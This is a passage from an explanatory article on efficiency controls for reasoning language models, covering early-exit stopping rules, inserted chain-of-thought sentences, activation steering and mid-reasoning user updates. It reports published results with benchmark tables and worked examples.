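A summary is less useful than the raw text for detecting repetition, because it may reduce twenty passes over the same doubt to one sentence about checking the result. A phrase counter or a second model would then have no repetition to detect. Customers can still count the tokens they pay for, measure how long they wait, and watch an agent's tool calls. A sudden rise in tokens may indicate a loop or a hard problem.

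Only the developer can therefore monitor such a model's reasoning directly, and even that may be getting harder. In September 2026, OpenAI reported reduced monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. This could be a problem even for the company's own monitors if they rely on the text, and it makes the internal signals more important.

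## When should a monitor stop the thinking?

A monitor should stop a trace when the tokens it saves are worth more than the correct answers it loses. Several stopping rules saved a fifth to a third of the tokens with almost no loss of accuracy when their developers tested them on mathematics and science. In an independent comparison on newer models, two of the better rules lowered accuracy by about 2 to 15 percentage points. The main danger is stopping a model that is still wrong but would have corrected itself.

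### How early exit works

*Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) breaks early exit into four parts. A program chooses checkpoints, such as every paragraph break or every "Wait". At each checkpoint, it estimates whether the reasoning so far is enough to answer from. A rule, usually a threshold on that estimate, determines whether to stop. If so, the program inserts the end-of-thinking marker and the model writes its answer.

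The estimate often comes from a trial answer. The program copies the trace, adds the marker to the copy and lets the model answer. If thinking should continue under the rule, the program discards the copy and the model resumes the original trace. The user still pays for the discarded tokens. Trial answers of 20 tokens at 50 checkpoints use 1,000 tokens, so a rule that shortens the trace by 800 tokens makes the response more expensive.

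### What a stopping rule gains and loses

Suppose a rule stops a model early on 100 problems, and we also know how each trace would have ended. The numbers are invented.

| Answer when stopped | Answer after full reasoning | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 70 |
| Wrong | Right (corrected) | 8 |
| Right | Wrong (spoiled) | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 18 |

Full reasoning scores 70 + 8 = 78, and stopping early scores 70 + 4 = 74, a loss of four correct answers. If stopping early cuts the average response from 6,000 tokens to 4,000, including the checks, it saves 200,000 tokens over 100 responses. That is 50,000 tokens for each lost answer, or 50 cents at $10 per million tokens. If a correct answer is worth more than that to the user, the model should be allowed to finish.

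If we swap the two middle rows, full reasoning corrects four answers and spoils eight, so it scores 74 and stopping scores 78. The rule then involves no trade-off, because it saves tokens and gets four more answers right.

A good monitor doesn't stop every trace, though. Let *s* be the number of problems that full reasoning would spoil and *c* the number it would correct. If the monitor stops a share *u* of the first kind while the answer is still right, and a share *v* of the second kind while it is still wrong, the number of right answers changes by

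$$us - vc$$

With *s* = 4 and *c* = 8, the monitor increases the number of correct answers only if *u* is more than twice *v*. For example, if it stops all four traces that would spoil a correct answer but only two of the eight that would fix a wrong one, the total is 78 + 4 − 2 = 80 correct answers, two more than with full reasoning.

Spoiling is real, but its average effect is small. Nguyen and colleagues took points where a forced answer was correct and checked answers forced later in the same trace. For OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B, the later answers were wrong 0.8% of the time on the 2026 AIME, 3.6% on MATH-500 and 13.3% on GPQA-Diamond. Some of these reversals are due to chance in sampling, so the researchers also drew eight answers at each of many random points. The average drop in accuracy from an earlier point to a later one was 1.2 percentage points larger than chance would produce.

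In the two models whose failed exits were classified, most stopping rules failed mainly by ending the thinking before the model had reached a reliable answer. This fits the original example better than the swapped version.

### Budgets and trial answers

The simplest rule is a fixed budget, which ends every trace after, for example, 4,000 tokens. It needs no checks, but it cuts off hard problems and lets easy ones run on. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025; a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who built TRACE) tested a similar rule that stops after a fixed number of intermediate answers. On MATH, an 8-billion-parameter distilled Llama scored about 82.5% with this rule and 87.4% with a rule based on its hidden states, using a similar number of tokens.

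Putting a word limit in the prompt can reduce accuracy more than skipping the reasoning altogether. When Min and colleagues did this with Qwen3-30B-Thinking, its average accuracy fell from 81.7% to 54.3%. Without any reasoning, it was 68.8%.

Other rules use trial answers. Answer Convergence stops the thinking when consecutive trial answers agree. Dynasor prompts the model for a trial answer at regular intervals and checks for both agreement and certainty. DEER prompts for one when the model reaches a word such as "Wait", and stops the thinking if the model is confident enough in that answer.

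Confidence here usually means the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its answer:

$$C = (p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n)^{1/n}$$

If the trial answer is "11:05" and its three tokens have probabilities of 0.97, 1.00 and 0.98, the confidence is 0.983. This measures how strongly the model favors the answer it would write now, which may be wrong.

### Estimating whether the answer is right

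PROBE, the method of Zhang and colleagues, tries to estimate correctness directly. They split traces at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", had Gemini 2.0 Flash find the intermediate answer in each piece, and compared it with the answer key. They then trained a small network to predict from the hidden state *e* at the end of a piece whether its answer was right:

$$p = \sigma\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(eW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2\big)$$

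Training sets the *W*s and *b*s, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and *σ* converts the result to a probability. In many cases a plain linear probe worked just as well.

This probe predicts whether the model's current answer is correct, whereas Boppana and colleagues' probe predicts the model's final answer. On MATH answers from the distilled Llama, the correctness probe rated a right answer above a wrong one 84% of the time. Its probabilities were also well calibrated, differing from the actual share of right answers by an average of 3 percentage points.

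On MATH, full reasoning scored 88.6%. Stopping at the first answer with a probability above 0.9 gave the same accuracy with 19% fewer tokens. A threshold of 0.85 saved 24% of the tokens and scored 88.2%. According to the abstract, the 24% saving came with no loss of performance, which is nearly true, since the difference is about two problems in 500.

Dang and colleagues independently tested PROBE on a 14-billion-parameter distilled model. On their letter-counting task, it cut tokens by about 25%, and accuracy fell from 73.4% to 73.1%. The training data came from the same task, so the result confirms the method but doesn't show that one probe will work for many tasks.

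The probe adds almost no computation, but Zhang and colleagues tested it on finished traces in which Gemini had already located the answers. A live system would have to find them itself, and the 19% and 24% figures don't include the computation needed to do so.

The model can also judge its own reasoning in words. *DTSR*, the method in *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026), asks the model at intervals whether its thinking so far is sufficient to derive the answer. It avoids requesting trial answers because, according to the paper, reasoning models are overconfident, especially when they are wrong. But a model that is overconfident in a wrong answer may be equally overconfident that its reasoning is sufficient.

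### Why a steady answer isn't enough

Min and colleagues argue that agreement and confidence show only that the model has an answer ready. The model may hold the same tentative answer for several steps while still testing it, and a rule based on the answer alone will stop the model before it finishes testing.

Their method, PUMA, therefore also checks whether the reasoning has stopped making progress. A small embedding model, which they trained to recognise redundant steps, compares each step with the one before. If the similarity is above 0.35, PUMA has the reasoning model give a trial answer, which must have a confidence above 0.98. At the next redundant step, PUMA has the model answer again, and it stops the reasoning only if the answer is the same and the confidence hasn't fallen by more than 0.03.

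These strict conditions can also prevent a monitor from saving a correct answer before the model changes it to a wrong one. In the six-step train trace from earlier, the trial answers were 10:55, 11:05, 11:05, 11:05, 10:55 and 10:55. A rule that stops at two matching answers would stop after step 3 with the right time. If PUMA's detector agreed with the judge, it would find only one redundant step, so PUMA would never reach its second check and the trace would end on the wrong time, 10:55.

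Min and colleagues compared the methods on MATH-500, two years of the AIME, GPQA-Diamond and OlympiadBench. Each cell gives the average accuracy and the share of tokens saved, where a method's token count includes its trial answers. A negative saving means the method used more tokens than full reasoning.

| Method | R1-Distill-7B | Nemotron-8B | Qwen3-30B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 58.0% | 64.3% | 81.7% |
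| Answer Convergence | 35.1%, saves 81.9% | 21.9%, saves 83.7% | 23.2%, saves 90.9% |
| Dynasor | 45.9%, saves 36.6% | 58.3%, saves −4.7% | 79.7%, saves 3.0% |
| DEER | 57.9%, saves 21.5% | 61.2%, saves −30.7% | 81.3%, saves 22.4% |
| PUMA | 60.2%, saves 35.6% | 64.7%, saves 20.1% | 82.5%, saves 28.2% |

Models seem to lose little accuracy with PUMA, but its apparent gains don't show that it improves accuracy. The average gives every benchmark the same weight, so one AIME problem counts for as much as about 17 MATH-500 problems. R1-Distill-7B's gain comes from solving four more AIME problems. On OlympiadBench, PUMA lowered all three models' accuracy by 0.9 to 2.7 points.

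DEER's odd result for Nemotron came from the extra tokens that checking uses. On GPQA-Diamond, the model generated more than four times as many tokens as with full reasoning, because DEER kept prompting it for trial answers that didn't pass. DEER also made R1-Distill-7B and the 14-billion-parameter version slower than full reasoning, while PUMA made them 1.40 and 1.28 times as fast, respectively. PUMA's redundancy detector took at most about 1% of the running time.

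When Min and colleagues removed parts of PUMA, accuracy on R1-Distill-7B fell by 4.1 points without the redundancy test, 2.9 without the agreement test, and 6.5 without the confidence test. These results support adding a test of the reasoning while keeping the tests of the answer.

A model can also learn to stop where PUMA would have stopped it, so the checks are no longer needed. Min and colleagues trained R1-Distill-7B further with reinforcement learning, using PUMA's exit points and a reward for shorter correct responses. On three benchmarks, the model's accuracy rose from 63.0% to 67.0%, and it used 34.9% fewer tokens. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised accuracy to 65.8% but did not reduce token use, so the token savings came from the exit points and length reward, while most of the accuracy gain came from the reinforcement learning itself.

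### Making "Wait" less likely

DyCon, the method of Tu and colleagues, makes words such as "Wait" less likely when its probe estimates that the rest of the problem is easy. The model can still continue if it gives those words a high enough score, and DyCon does not force it to stop.

The probe's training target is a difficulty *d*, based on *r*, the number of tokens left in the trace:

$$d = \frac{\ln(1+r) - m}{M - m}$$

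Here *m* and *M* are the smallest and largest values of ln(1 + *r*) in the training traces, so *d* runs from 0 to 1. The logarithm keeps a few very long traces from dominating. If the largest *r* is 10,000 and the smallest is 0, a step with 100 tokens left has a difficulty of 0.5.

DyCon then subtracts an amount that depends on *d* from the scores of the reflection words. In the example at the start, where "So" has a score of 2, "Wait" 1 and "Alternatively" 0, the model continues with "So" 66.5% of the time at temperature 1. Subtracting 2 from the scores of "Wait" and "Alternatively" raises this to 93.6%.

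A method called NoWait suppresses the reflection words throughout, without estimating the difficulty. Tu and colleagues compared it with the difficulty-based method and DEER on R1-Distill-7B.

| Method | MATH-500 | Tokens | AIME 2024 | Tokens | AIME 2025 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 92.0% | 3,955 | 50.0% | 13,008 | 36.7% | 15,245 |
| NoWait | 89.6% | 2,702 | 40.0% | 7,281 | 26.7% | 9,302 |
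| DEER | 89.8% | 2,143 | 49.2% | 9,839 | 36.7% | 7,257 |
| DyCon | 92.0% | 3,216 | 53.3% | 10,906 | 36.7% | 12,415 |

NoWait saved more tokens but lost ten points on each AIME, so reflection evidently helps on hard problems, and adjusting the suppression preserves that benefit. On AIME 2025, DEER matched DyCon's accuracy with far fewer tokens. But on a set of MMLU algebra questions, DEER cut accuracy from 90% to 79%, while DyCon scored 91%. DyCon's check needs only one small multiplication per step and no trial answers, but like PROBE, it requires access to the model's hidden states.

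### The same rules on newer models

Most of these results come from people testing their own methods. Nguyen and colleagues used five open models to compare ten methods that others had developed. They recorded one full trace per problem and replayed it to test every method on the same text. They counted all generated tokens, including trial answers, but assumed that reusing text the model had already processed took no extra compute.

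The average accuracies on five mathematics and science benchmarks were:

| Method | Gemma 4 E4B | gpt-oss-20B | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | R1-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 59.0% | 82.4% | 80.2% | 82.1% | 74.9% |
| DEER | 57.3% | 77.3% | 68.6% | 74.0% | 71.5% |
| PUMA | 56.4% | 79.9% | 65.1% | 78.4% | 72.0% |
| Answer Convergence | 57.7% | 74.1% | 65.6% | 72.1% | 70.5% |
| Dynasor | 56.3% | 70.9% | 51.9% | 59.9% | 62.3% |
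| DTSR (adapted) | 58.6% | 70.4% | 52.9% | 53.9% | 51.7% |
| No reasoning | 29.7% | 38.1% | 46.9% | 51.3% | 29.7% |

In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, PUMA lost between 2.5 and 15.1 points, much more than in its developers' tests. They used its original detector, which may not suit the way these models write. Answer Convergence lost only 1 to 15 points, compared with 23 to 59 in the tests by Min and colleagues. The models differ, but such a large gap suggests that details like how often a program checks matter about as much as the choice of signal.

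To compare accuracy and cost together, Nguyen and colleagues calculate how much of the possible gain over no reasoning a method achieves, and multiply it by its token efficiency:

$$\frac{a - a_0}{a_H - a_0} \times \min\left(1, \frac{C_H}{C}\right)$$

Here *a* is the method's accuracy, *C* is the number of tokens it uses, *a*₀ is the accuracy with no reasoning, and *a*H and *C*H are the accuracy and token count of an ideal rule that uses the answer key to pick the smallest budget that works. EntroCut scores 0.269 for Qwen3.5-4B, although it loses ten answers in every hundred. Another method loses none but saves almost no tokens, and it scores 0.151. The formula sets how much accuracy counts relative to saved tokens, and a user who gives accuracy more weight would reverse the ranking.

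### When the marker doesn't end the reasoning

A stopping rule can pick a good moment and still fail, because the model may keep reasoning after the end-of-thinking marker is inserted. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, tested the stopping rules DEER and Dynasor on four open models. They counted how often a model kept reasoning after the inserted marker and later wrote its own. With DEER, this happened on 33.9% of problems for QwQ-32B and 16.3% for the 14-billion-parameter distilled Qwen, but on less than 3% for Qwen3-14B and the smallest distilled model.

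The text between the two markers looked like more reasoning. In the 14-billion-parameter distilled model, it usually contained "Wait", while the text after the second marker usually didn't. On the AIME problems where this happened with DEER, the median length before the second marker was 4,674 tokens. The model resumed more often when the exit removed more reasoning, so the largest apparent savings are the least certain. On MATH-500, it resumed about 40% of the time when DEER had cut at least nine-tenths of the trace, and never when the model had ended its own reasoning.

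Koh and colleagues suspected that the model pays too little attention to a marker it didn't write. When they increased its attention to the marker while it was answering, it resumed reasoning much less often. But some of the resumed reasoning had been useful. On the 99 MATH-500 problems where the distilled model had resumed reasoning, accuracy fell from 91.9% to 79.8%. It rose on the other 401, so overall accuracy hardly changed.

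Nguyen and colleagues also saw models continue reasoning after forced exits. Qwen3.5-4B did so after nearly half of the earliest exits, while gpt-oss-20B almost never did. The researchers counted words such as "actually" as signs of reasoning, so these rates are approximate. They also capped final answers at 2,048 tokens, so a model that resumed reasoning could have run out of tokens before answering. This may be one reason Qwen3.5-4B lost so much accuracy.

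### Thresholds tuned on mathematics

A threshold of 0.9 means the same thing on a new task only if the probe is still calibrated there, and even a move to harder mathematics problems can make the threshold unsafe. When Zhang and colleagues applied their MATH-trained probe to the AIME, the average gap between its probabilities and the actual share of right answers grew from 3 percentage points to 28. The probe was probably too confident on the AIME, since about 77% of the distilled Llama's intermediate answers were right on MATH and only 35% on the AIME.

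Boppana and colleagues had more success with a probe trained on MMLU, which they used on GPQA-Diamond without retraining. With DeepSeek-R1, stopping at 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux, and stopping at 80% saved 50% on GPQA-Diamond. (The abstract gives savings of up to 80% and 30%.) Both kept 97% of the original accuracy, so a model that had answered 90 of 100 questions correctly would lose about three of those answers. The probe remained well calibrated, but the two thresholds differ, and choosing one for a new task would require test questions with known answers. The method also relies on every question having the same four options.

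Factual questions are harder for current stopping rules. On two benchmarks of common misconceptions and invented facts, Qwen3.5-4B scored 56.9% with full reasoning and 52.4% with none, but only 46.5% when DEER stopped it partway. DEER raised R1-Qwen3-8B's score from 54.0% to 56.5%. Nguyen and colleagues' ideal rule reached 73.0% for that model, but one of the benchmarks uses yes-or-no questions, on which a rule that is allowed to pick the first right answer from several attempts will often succeed by luck.

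### Answers too long to test

Trial answers suit problems whose answer is a number or a letter. In programming, Nguyen and colleagues found that an answer averaged around 600 tokens, so 20 trial answers would take 12,000. Shortening the trial answers doesn't help, because the first 20 tokens are usually just imports and a function's name. They left the methods that compare complete trial answers out of their main programming comparison because those methods use so many tokens.

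The confidence formula also fails for long answers such as programs. If a three-token answer contains one token with a probability of 0.5 and the others are certain, its confidence is 0.79 and PUMA would reject it. A 100-token program with one such token has a confidence of 0.993 and would pass, even if the whole program depends on that token. Agreement between programs is also hard to judge, since two programs can look different and do the same thing.

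On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, Dynasor, which monitors the answer, made R1-Distill-7B use three times as many tokens and lowered its accuracy by 8.8 points. PUMA, which monitors the reasoning, used 19% fewer tokens and lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, but Min and colleagues first had to raise its similarity threshold from 0.35 to 0.50. Monitoring the reasoning is therefore more promising here than monitoring the answer. These studies don't show what a stopping rule should preserve in essays or advice, where there is no single right answer.

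### A loop with no answer

In the example with 100 problems, the model got 18 wrong whether or not the monitor stopped it. Stopping early on those problems loses no correct answers and may save the most tokens, especially if the model is looping. But rules that wait for a confident answer may never stop such a trace, because the model never settles on one.

PUMA has a fallback for this, called the Loop Breaker. After 50 steps, it stops the model if several redundant steps occur in a row and the best trial answer so far had a confidence of at least 0.8. Without the fallback, the saving on R1-Distill-7B fell from 35.6% to 22.6%. Between 53% and 68% of the traces the Loop Breaker stopped were wrong both with and without it, so much of the reasoning it cut wouldn't have helped.

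If no trial answer reaches 0.8, even the Loop Breaker lets the model continue. A program could still force an answer, but that answer would be close to a guess. A guess has a 25% chance of being right with four options and a 0.1% chance on the AIME, where there are 1,000 possible answers. Once a verbatim loop is certain, ending it and reporting a failure is usually better than letting the model repeat itself up to the token limit. Early loop alarms are often false, so after one it may be better to try redirecting the reasoning before giving up on it.

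## Can a model be redirected in the middle of its reasoning?

A model can be redirected in the middle of its reasoning, but not reliably. A program can add a sentence to the chain of thought or change the model's hidden states, and the model continues from there. One added sentence shortened two models' chains of thought by about a quarter with almost no loss of accuracy. However, models tend to generate objections to text they didn't write. This helps them recover from inserted errors, but it can also make them reject a correction. In one set of tests, correcting the problem late in the reasoning lowered accuracy by up to 60%.

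### A sentence in the model's own voice

A sentence added to the chain of thought can influence everything the model writes after it. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) describes a simple way to add one. A monitor checks whether the text so far ends with a string from a list of triggers. If it does, the monitor appends a prepared sentence and lets the model continue. The trigger can be the marker that opens or closes the reasoning, or a word such as "wait".

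To reduce overthinking, the researchers added a first-person sentence at the opening marker, telling the model to solve the problem "without thinking too much". They tested this on MATH-500 against a similar request in the prompt. Each cell gives accuracy and average reasoning length in tokens.

| Model | No instruction | Request in prompt | Sentence in reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-14B | 89.4%, 3,281 | 88.8%, 2,836 | 88.6%, 2,494 | 89.4%, 2,043 |
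| R1-Distill-32B | 90.8%, 3,101 | 89.4%, 2,718 | 90.0%, 2,388 | 89.6%, 1,891 |
| QwQ-32B | 90.0%, 3,926 | 89.8%, 3,454 | 90.6%, 3,781 | 91.6%, 3,151 |

For the distilled models, the sentence worked better than the request, and using both cut the reasoning by 38% and 39%. For QwQ-32B, the sentence alone cut it by only 4%, less than the request did. These models solve about nine in ten MATH-500 problems, so the test can't show whether the sentence would cause underthinking on harder ones.

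The method also helps models follow instructions. On prompts with checkable requirements, such as avoiding commas, R1-Distill-32B met every requirement 70.4% of the time. Repeating the requirements in the prompt raised this to 75.2%, and repeating them at the start of the reasoning raised it to 77.1%. This may be because the model gave more weight to its own reasoning than to the prompt, as the researchers saw in its attention maps.

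Where the sentence goes matters more than whether it is in the first or second person. The researchers tested different positions on XSTest, a set of harmful requests mixed with harmless ones that sound harmful. Without an added sentence, the distilled models refused fewer than 20% of the harmful requests. A sentence at the start of the reasoning that described the model as a helpful, respectful and honest assistant raised the refusal rate by more than 40 percentage points. The same sentence had less effect in the middle or near the end. Changing it from the first person to the second made little difference.

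The researchers suggest that reasoning becomes harder to redirect the longer it has gone on. That would be a problem for loop monitors, which can't raise an alarm until the reasoning is well under way. But the position test was about refusing requests, where an early decision may shape the whole response, so the effect could be weaker in mathematics.

### Pausing for outside feedback

A fixed sentence can't respond to what the model has written. In Think-with-Me, the method of Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Model Scaling*, an outside evaluator reads the reasoning and comments on it. (This is a different team from the Wang and colleagues who introduced the term "underthinking".) It works like this:

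1. The model reasons until it writes a chosen word, such as "wait", and the program pauses it.
2. The evaluator, either another language model or a person, judges whether the steps are sound and whether they have reached a final answer.
3. Depending on those two judgements, the evaluator advises the model to continue, stop, change direction or improve what it has.
4. The program inserts the advice between special tags, and the model resumes.
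5. After ten rounds of feedback, the program closes the reasoning and makes the model answer.

Wang and colleagues chose these pauses after studying 200 MATH-500 problems. Extending the reasoning at such words raised accuracy if the trace hadn't yet reached the right answer and lowered it if the trace already had. An evaluator can therefore help by judging whether the trace has reached the right answer.

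They also trained the model to use the feedback, with GRPO and a reward for correctness, correct format and short responses. For a correct response of length *L*, the length reward is

$$0.5 - \frac{L - L_{\min}}{L_{\max} - L_{\min}}$$

where the minimum and maximum come from the group of responses to the same problem. The shortest response in the group gets 0.5 if it is correct, and the longest gets −0.5. A wrong response can lose reward for being long but never gains any for being short, so the model has no incentive to give up quickly.

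The main test gave every model a limit of about 8,000 tokens. The evaluator was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and the reasoning model was R1-Distill-7B.

| Method | MATH-500 | Tokens | AIME 2024 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-7B alone | 84.1% | 1,864 | 40.0% | 3,375 |
| Trained with a length penalty only | 87.8% | 1,356 | 45.7% | 2,322 |
| Feedback without training | 75.2% | 1,191 | 33.8% | 2,151 |
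| Think-with-Me | 90.6% | 1,082 | 73.9% | 1,183 |
| QwQ-32B alone | 84.3% | 2,540 | 66.7% | 4,053 |

The row for feedback without training is the most relevant to redirecting an ordinary model. The same feedback helped the untrained model on GPQA but made it less accurate on both benchmarks than it was without feedback, so good feedback isn't enough if the model hasn't learned to use it.

The timing and detail of the feedback also mattered. AIME accuracy was 38.3% when the program paused the model at fixed lengths instead of at chosen words, and 44.1% when the evaluator gave only binary feedback.

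The evaluator is ten times as large as the reasoning model, but it scored only 16.7% on the AIME by itself, so it can't simply have been supplying the answers. The evaluator's quality did matter, since accuracy reached 63.3% with a 32-billion-parameter evaluator and 76.6% with the larger Kimi K2.

The token savings are less certain. The counts include the feedback but not the evaluator's reading of the trace. The abstract gives an 81% reduction in reasoning length on the AIME compared with QwQ-32B, but the main results give 71%. Other tables put Think-with-Me's average at 1,998 tokens instead of 1,183, which would be a reduction of 51%. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, QwQ-32B reached 73.3%, almost the same accuracy as Think-with-Me, using 8,794 tokens.

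Volunteers could also do the evaluator's job. On a smaller sample, AIME accuracy was 61.6% with human feedback, 65.6% with the evaluator model and 44.4% with neither. The volunteers commented about four times per AIME problem and spent a total of 27 seconds on each problem. Few people would do that for every request, but it could be worthwhile when a mistake would have serious consequences.

### Steering and word suppression

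A program can also redirect a model without adding text, by changing its hidden states directly. Researchers call this steering. *SEAL* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses it to make reflection less likely. The method splits reasoning traces at blank lines and sorts the pieces by keyword. A piece that starts with "Wait" or contains "let me check" is reflection, one that starts with "Alternatively" is a transition to another approach, and the rest is execution, the actual working.

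They collect the hidden state at the end of each piece, average the states for each type, and subtract:

$$S = \bar{H}_{\text{execution}} - \bar{H}_{\text{reflection and transition}}$$

While the model is solving a new problem, the program adds this vector to the hidden state at every blank line:

$$\tilde{H} = H + \alpha S$$

The strength *α* is usually 1. Real vectors have thousands of numbers, but an example with two shows the arithmetic. If the states before execution steps average (3, 1) and those before the other two types together average (1, 2), then *S* is (2, −1). Adding *S* to a state of (1.5, 2) gives (3.5, 1), which is closer to the execution average.

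Chen and colleagues compared steering with suppressing words such as "wait" and "alternatively". On MATH-500, the accuracies and token counts were:

| Model | Temperature | Unchanged | Words suppressed | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 0 | 67.0%, 4,526 | 76.6%, 3,340 | 78.0%, 3,154 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 0.6 | 79.9%, 4,021 | 80.3%, 3,218 | 81.6%, 2,976 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 0 | 85.8%, 3,389 | 87.4%, 2,807 | 89.4%, 2,661 |
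| R1-Distill-7B | 0.6 | 89.7%, 3,334 | 90.3%, 2,831 | 91.3%, 2,695 |

The 11-point accuracy gain highlighted in SEAL's abstract is for the smallest model at temperature zero. Raising the temperature to 0.6 without steering helped that model slightly more, so much of SEAL's gain at temperature zero probably came from preventing loops. With sampling, its gain shrank to 1.7 points. The token savings held up better, at 26% and 19% for the two models.

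The vector came from mathematics problems, but it also improved performance on programming. At temperature 0.6, it raised R1-Distill-7B's score on LiveCodeBench from 49.7% to 56.3%, compared with 53.8% for word suppression.

When Chen and colleagues suppressed the usual reflection words by lowering their scores, the model reflected more often in other words, such as "let me double-check". Steering reduced these reworded steps as well. Stronger steering removed more reflection but did not always improve accuracy, and steering against execution cut R1-Distill-7B's accuracy from 85.8% to 65.0%.

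Later work has tried to make the vector more precise. *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that keywords also pick out unstable points, which dilute the vector. It filters out these points and removes the part of the vector that reflects individual questions. But the original method is still in use. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026), which studies reasoning models after pruning (removing some of their parameters), builds its own SEAL vector from another set of mathematics problems.

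Steering changes how likely the model is to reflect, but it can't specify which fact is settled or which approach has failed. A program has to add text with that information, and the model has to act on it.

### How models react to altered reasoning

In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) altered the reasoning traces of nine open models to find out how models handle text they didn't write. They used 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems that every model could solve. They made seven kinds of change at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through the trace. The model that wrote the trace then continued each altered version eight times, and they counted a recovery if at least five answers were right.

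The models recovered from nearly all the changes. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst, while the two strongest stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps separated by some of their own reasoning. Early changes did more harm than late ones. Late changes should be easier to recover from because the trace already contains more sound reasoning, and often the answer. Recovery would probably be less common on problems the model finds hard, which the selection excluded.

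Recovering took extra tokens. The table gives the change in trace length, not counting the inserted text, for eight models.

| Change to the trace | Change in length |
|---|---|
| A correct step written by another model | −0.3% to 14% |
| The reasoning so far, reworded | −62% to 238% |
| Random characters in the latest step | 6% to 111% |
| A paragraph from Wikipedia | 53% to 665% |
| A wrong step | 9% to 32% |
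| A false mathematical fact | 11% to 66% |
| The start of reasoning about another topic | 21% to 146% |

The table leaves out Phi-4-reasoning-plus, whose traces became at least four times as long after every change, even when the change was a correct step. The inserted text probably wasn't the main reason for the increase.

Irrelevant text lengthened traces more than a plausible mistake did. When a paragraph about slavery interrupted an algebra problem, one model wrote "Wait, hold on" and returned to the algebra, but smaller models could take much longer to recover.

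The models usually recovered by expressing doubt. In unaltered traces, about 15% of sentences questioned the preceding reasoning. That share rose sharply after most changes and returned to normal within about five sentences. Rewording the trace, however, removed most of the doubt from the earlier text, and the models continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in only 8% of sentences. Seven of the nine models wrote less after this change, and it lowered accuracy more consistently than any other.

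Doubt also helps a model detect that something has gone wrong, which is another reason to be careful with word suppression and steering. The comparison is imperfect because rewording changes more than the level of doubt, but von Recum and colleagues checked 100 reworded traces by hand and found that the content was preserved.

On the logic problems, adding "Wait" after the change raised the recovery rate by 20.5 percentage points when the change was early reasoning about another topic. It raised the rate by about one point or less when the change was a wrong step or a false fact, probably because the models already recovered from most of those.

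### When the user interrupts

Users may interrupt a model because they are in a hurry or because they notice that they gave it a wrong number. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, tested both situations, mainly on Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2.

Asking a model to hurry worked on easy problems, with little effect on accuracy. On the AIME and on programming problems, it lowered accuracy by up to 30%. The Qwen and gpt-oss models sometimes ended their reasoning within a few tokens and gave a wrong answer, which Wu and colleagues call "panic". When the request came near the end of the reasoning, models sometimes wrote more than they would have without it, because they discussed the request.

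To test corrections, the researchers changed a detail in each problem, let the model start on the altered version, and then gave it the original detail as an update. In the train problem, for example, the model might start with a journey of 75 minutes and be told halfway through its reasoning that the journey takes 85, which changes the arrival time from 10:55 to 11:05.

The models often rejected updates even though they had instructions to expect them. In one programming problem, scores ran from 0 to *y*, and an update changed this to 1 to *y*. The model went back and forth between the two ranges because the update contradicted the original problem. Wu and colleagues call this self-doubt and attribute roughly 80% of the errors after updates to it, though gpt-oss-20B showed little of it. The share is approximate because GPT-5 sorted the errors and the researchers checked its labels only informally.

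Adding a short statement after the update, written in the model's voice, helped a great deal. The program wrote that the model had verified that the update came from the user and would now revise its reasoning. This solved the problem on GSM8K and MATH-500 and reduced it on the AIME and in programming. A reworded statement worked equally well. Sending the update as a new user message worked slightly less well than putting it in the reasoning with this statement.

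Updating a model mid-reasoning usually took less reasoning than starting again. On programming problems, gpt-oss-20B never needed more than 110% of its normal amount of reasoning, even when the update came late. But Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller model, handled updates poorly even on grade-school problems.

Users can't interrupt every model in this way. Wu and colleagues report that the APIs of closed models don't support changes during reasoning, so they could only test GPT-5.4-mini through a rough substitute. Some software for running chat models, such as SillyTavern, has workarounds like inserting a new user message or discarding the trace and starting again. Users usually still stop the model, edit the request and restart, which discards the work done so far.

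### From alarm to outcome

Suppose a model is working on an old puzzle. Someone removes two diagonally opposite corners from a chessboard. Can 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, cover the rest? The trace is invented:

> The board has 64 squares and two are missing, so 62 are left. That takes 31 dominoes, so the number fits. I'll lay them row by row. Two squares are left at the end, and they don't touch. Did I count correctly? 64 minus 2 is 62, and that takes 31 dominoes. The number fits. I'll lay them row by row again. Two squares are left. Maybe I miscounted. There are 62 squares, and that takes 31 dominoes.

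A second model, acting as the monitor, raises an alarm at the third count. The program cuts the trace back to the end of the first attempt, so that the repetitions are no longer in the input. It then adds a note in the model's voice:

> I've established that 62 squares are left and that 31 dominoes is the right number, so counting squares won't settle this. Laying dominoes row by row hasn't worked. I'll try an approach I haven't used yet.

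If the note works, the model might continue:

> Every domino covers one black square and one white square. The missing corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other are left. Covering them with 31 dominoes would need 31 of each, so it can't be done.

None of the studies discussed here tested this exact sequence, but their results suggest several ways it could fail. The model may not know another approach. When Pipis and colleagues restarted one trace at the final loop, a small model almost never made progress. The note could mention colouring the squares, but then the monitor would have done the hardest part itself.

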